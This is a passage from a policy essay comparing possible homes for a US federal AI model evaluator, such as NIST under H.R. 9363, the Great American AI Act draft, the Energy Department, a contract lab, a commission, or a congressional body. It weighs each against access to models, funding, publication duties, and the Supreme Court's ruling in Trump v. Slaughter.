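But a company that expected only leniency would ask for much the same thing. The Commerce evaluator cannot fine anyone or stop a launch, while states can pass laws that do both. Companies would therefore benefit greatly if federal testing replaced state law, even if the testers were excellent. The public seems to have a similar suspicion. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

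The companies probably want both expertise and a friendly examiner. Their requests so far do not distinguish between these motives, because a bigger voluntary evaluator would place almost no burden on them. Their position on rules that would burden them is more revealing. A company that wants expertise should be willing to pay fees for more testers and to let them publish an unfavourable verdict once it has fixed the flaw. Supporting the evaluator's budget but resisting publication would suggest that a company wants a friendly examiner.

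### H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. The bill has one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none a week later (House Science Committee, *Full Committee Markup*).

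The House Science Committee worked from a revised text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and added three amendments, on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. None of them concerned where the evaluator is housed, what it publishes or how it deals with companies.

The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST. The center would measure risks to national and economic security and also support America's continued leadership in AI, so the bill would write the conflict between these two missions into law. It expressly denies the director any power to regulate. The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director, who would have no fixed term.

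The center would have to evaluate both American systems and those of "foreign adversaries". This would be useful because all the assessments it published in 2026 were of Chinese models. But the director "may" publish the new evaluations and is not required to, so the center could meet its legal duty by testing both groups and reporting only on China.

The clause does give the decision to the director rather than the secretary or the White House, so a director who received another order like the one in June 2026 could cite the law. But the secretary could presumably dismiss the director, so this would mainly help a director willing to lose the job. Publications would also go through NIST's usual internal review where practicable, which might protect them a little from political editing.

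The center could not publish information a company had shared with it unless the company agreed. This information would also be exempt from requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Trade secrets need some protection of this kind, but it is unclear whether the clause covers test results. If a company lends the center a model and the testers find that its safeguards fail, the finding comes from the testers, but a cautious government lawyer might still ask for the company's consent before the center publishes it.

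On that reading, companies could approve publication of good results and refuse it for bad ones. The bill does not require a public list of tests, so readers could not tell whether a company had refused publication or nobody had tested the model. The clause would matter much less for Chinese open-weight models, because the testers can download those without receiving anything from the developer. It could therefore preserve the present imbalance between reports on Chinese and American models. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that the center's own findings do not belong to the company would remove most of the problem.

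No federal, state, local or tribal government could use what a company shared with the center to regulate the activity concerned. This addresses a fear of such use that the Commerce Department created in June 2026, when it restricted the export of two Anthropic models that its own evaluator seems to have tested. A company can be more candid if what it says cannot lead to a licence requirement. However, a regulator might learn of a serious danger from the center and be unable to act until it had found the same evidence elsewhere.

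The 2002 law on building failures lets NIST demand evidence and requires it to publish. H.R. 9363 does neither.

The clause allows but does not require the secretary to study whether to move the center to another Commerce agency or make it an agency of its own within the department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed the departments of Energy, War (the Pentagon) and State, but the clause does not mention any option outside Commerce. It also leaves the study to the secretary, who would have the least reason to recommend giving up the center. If the secretary carries out a study, Congress must receive it within 30 days.

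**Access to the White House.** The director would be entitled to join any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convened. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the president's science office, without going through the secretary. This is probably the bill's most valuable clause. No one from the evaluator was in the first meetings where officials discussed Anthropic's models in June 2026. Under this law, officials would have had to invite its director, but they would not have had to answer the director's advice. A duty to respond in writing would make that advice harder to ignore.

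The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the present appropriation but less than a quarter of what UK AISI gets. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Transformer reports that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. The center could hire up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte also proposed removing that limit, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number.

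The whole section would expire after five years. This would force Congress to reconsider the center, which is reasonable in a field that changes so fast, but it would also let companies and politicians threaten to let the center lapse. Until then, a hostile president couldn't abolish the center without Congress, but could still leave it without a good director or keep its findings private.

By August the House had not scheduled a vote on the bill, according to Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress. The bill has not become law, and if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

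### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte also drafted a much larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June, would have the commerce secretary set up the center without placing it in NIST. The center would cooperate with NIST's laboratories, but it would be closer to the secretary and farther from the measurement scientists whose habits are the best argument for keeping it in NIST.

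Under the draft, the center would license private auditors, and large developers would have to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center would also set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, review their reports, and refer possible violations to the attorney general. Transformer notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. Even so, a company could no longer avoid all outside examination by refusing the center's own tests.

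The draft authorises $100 million a year for three years and lets the center charge fees to auditors and large developers. The fees would go into a separate account that the center could spend without a further vote. This money would be fairly secure, because large developers could avoid the fees only by leaving the business. However, the center would expire after three years, sooner than under H.R. 9363.

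The draft has the same consent clause as H.R. 9363, but it would do less harm here. Developers would have to publish the results of their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they released a model, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for knowingly misleading statements in those reports. The center would also publish summaries of auditors' findings, but only in aggregate. A hospital buying a model could see how developers were doing in general, but would have to rely on the developer's own report for that model.

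The draft also repeats the ban on using companies' information for regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the center's duty to refer auditors' findings for enforcement, because the draft's protected sources include organisations able to evaluate advanced AI, which would seem to cover auditors. Lawyers for a company facing enforcement would surely point out the conflict.

Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft when Transformer wrote about it in July. Most Democrats disliked its limits on state AI laws, and its sponsors had begun trying to pass parts of it separately. Companies want those limits, so the draft offers them in exchange for compulsory audits and fees.

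### The Energy Department and a contract laboratory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and make developers of advanced AI take part. A developer that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Legal compulsion would secure access for evaluators in any department, so the case for choosing Energy has to rest on other advantages.

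The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and it has scientists with security clearances and some of the world's fastest computers. But ten of its laboratories joined the Commerce evaluator's taskforce on national security in 2024, so the government can use much of this expertise without moving the evaluator there. A move would also risk losing the small team that already knows how to test models, since nobody can order its members to come along.

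The Energy Department also has a mission conflict. Transformer mentions its supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the department uses their models in its own research. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 because people no longer trusted it to do both. An evaluator at Energy would be less likely than one at Commerce to worry about exports, but its department would be a partner of the companies it tested.

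A government could also pay an outside organization to run the tests. A federally funded research and development center is a laboratory that a university, company or nonprofit runs for an agency under a long contract. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE. Staff at these centers are not civil servants, so the centers can pay more and hire faster than an agency can. An agency can also create one without a new statute.

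Such a laboratory would have some distance from politicians, but how much would depend on the contract. If Commerce wrote the contract, paid the bills and approved each report, the public would have little more reason to believe the laboratory than to believe Commerce. A contract that guaranteed publication would be better, though the department could decline to renew it. Companies might also be slower to share an unreleased model with a contractor, particularly one that worked for their rivals.

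### What the Supreme Court left of independence

Many critics of economic ministries would prefer an independent agency. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in 2023, two years before they chose the Department of Energy. A new agency could be a cabinet department, but the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, so a new department would change the evaluator's mission more than its independence.

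Congress used to have another option, a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely removed this option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required, and six of the nine justices held that he was entitled to do so.

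Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. It overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's members from dismissal. The same rule would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator that could license models or block their release.

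The Court left some exceptions open, including the Federal Reserve, whose position it linked to the early national banks. An AI evaluator has no comparable history. In a separate ruling, the Court found that the administration had not let a member of the Federal Reserve's board argue her case before Trump dismissed her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

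The more relevant exception concerns bodies without executive power. Roberts noted that an earlier case had contrasted the power to bring lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes his statement that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Testing models and publishing the results seems much like investigating and informing. However, the Court did not define the exception's limits, and an evaluator that also negotiated for the government or advised the president might fall outside it.

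An American evaluator may therefore have power over companies or protection from the president, but probably not both. In Verasight's survey, 80% of adults would let the federal government block a risky system, but an evaluator with that power would probably lack protection from the president. Congress could divide the work between a protected body that tests systems and publishes the results and an ordinary department that decides whether to act. The department would need a legal duty to respond to the findings, because otherwise it could ignore them.

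The safest place for the protected body would be inside Congress, next to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot remove him. An evaluator there could have published its reports in June 2026 even if the White House objected. But intelligence agencies might share less with it, and it would have to build a testing team from nothing. Congress could also stop funding it, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Roberts warned in *Slaughter* that freeing an agency from the president often only makes it more obedient to Congress.

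| Home | Access to models | Staff | Speed | Protection | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, under H.R. 9363 | Voluntary | Keeps the present team and adds up to 15 well-paid experts | 60 days after the bill passes | Legal basis for five years | Director may publish but need not |
| Commerce outside NIST, under the Great American AI Act | Voluntary tests, compulsory private audits | Much more money, less contact with NIST's scientists | 60 days for the center, longer for licensed audits | Fees, but a legal basis for only three years | Summaries of audits, under the same secretary |
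| Energy, under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Compulsory | Weapons scientists, but could lose present testers | Needs a law and a new team | President can still give orders | No duty to promote trade, but a partner of AI companies |
| Contract laboratory | Voluntary | Higher pay, faster hiring | Needs no new law | As good as its contract | Depends on a guaranteed right to publish |
| New commission with power to block models | Compulsory | Must recruit | Slow | President can dismiss its members | Single mission, but exposed to the White House |
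| Evaluator working for Congress | Voluntary unless a law compels companies | Must recruit, and may see fewer secrets | Slow | President cannot dismiss its head, but Congress can cut its funds | Free to publish what a president dislikes |

Congress can protect an agency in ways other than shielding its officials from dismissal. *Slaughter* does not prevent it from requiring an executive agency to publish its results or from funding the agency with fees. Congress can also make dismissals more embarrassing. For example, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog. Trump ignored that rule when he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A duty to publish might work better, because a court can more easily order an agency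 to release a report than make a president work with someone he has dismissed.

Britain has no such constitutional obstacle. Parliament could give UK AISI a director whom ministers could not freely dismiss, the power to examine models without a company's consent, and a right to publish. A later Parliament could repeal all of this by an ordinary vote.
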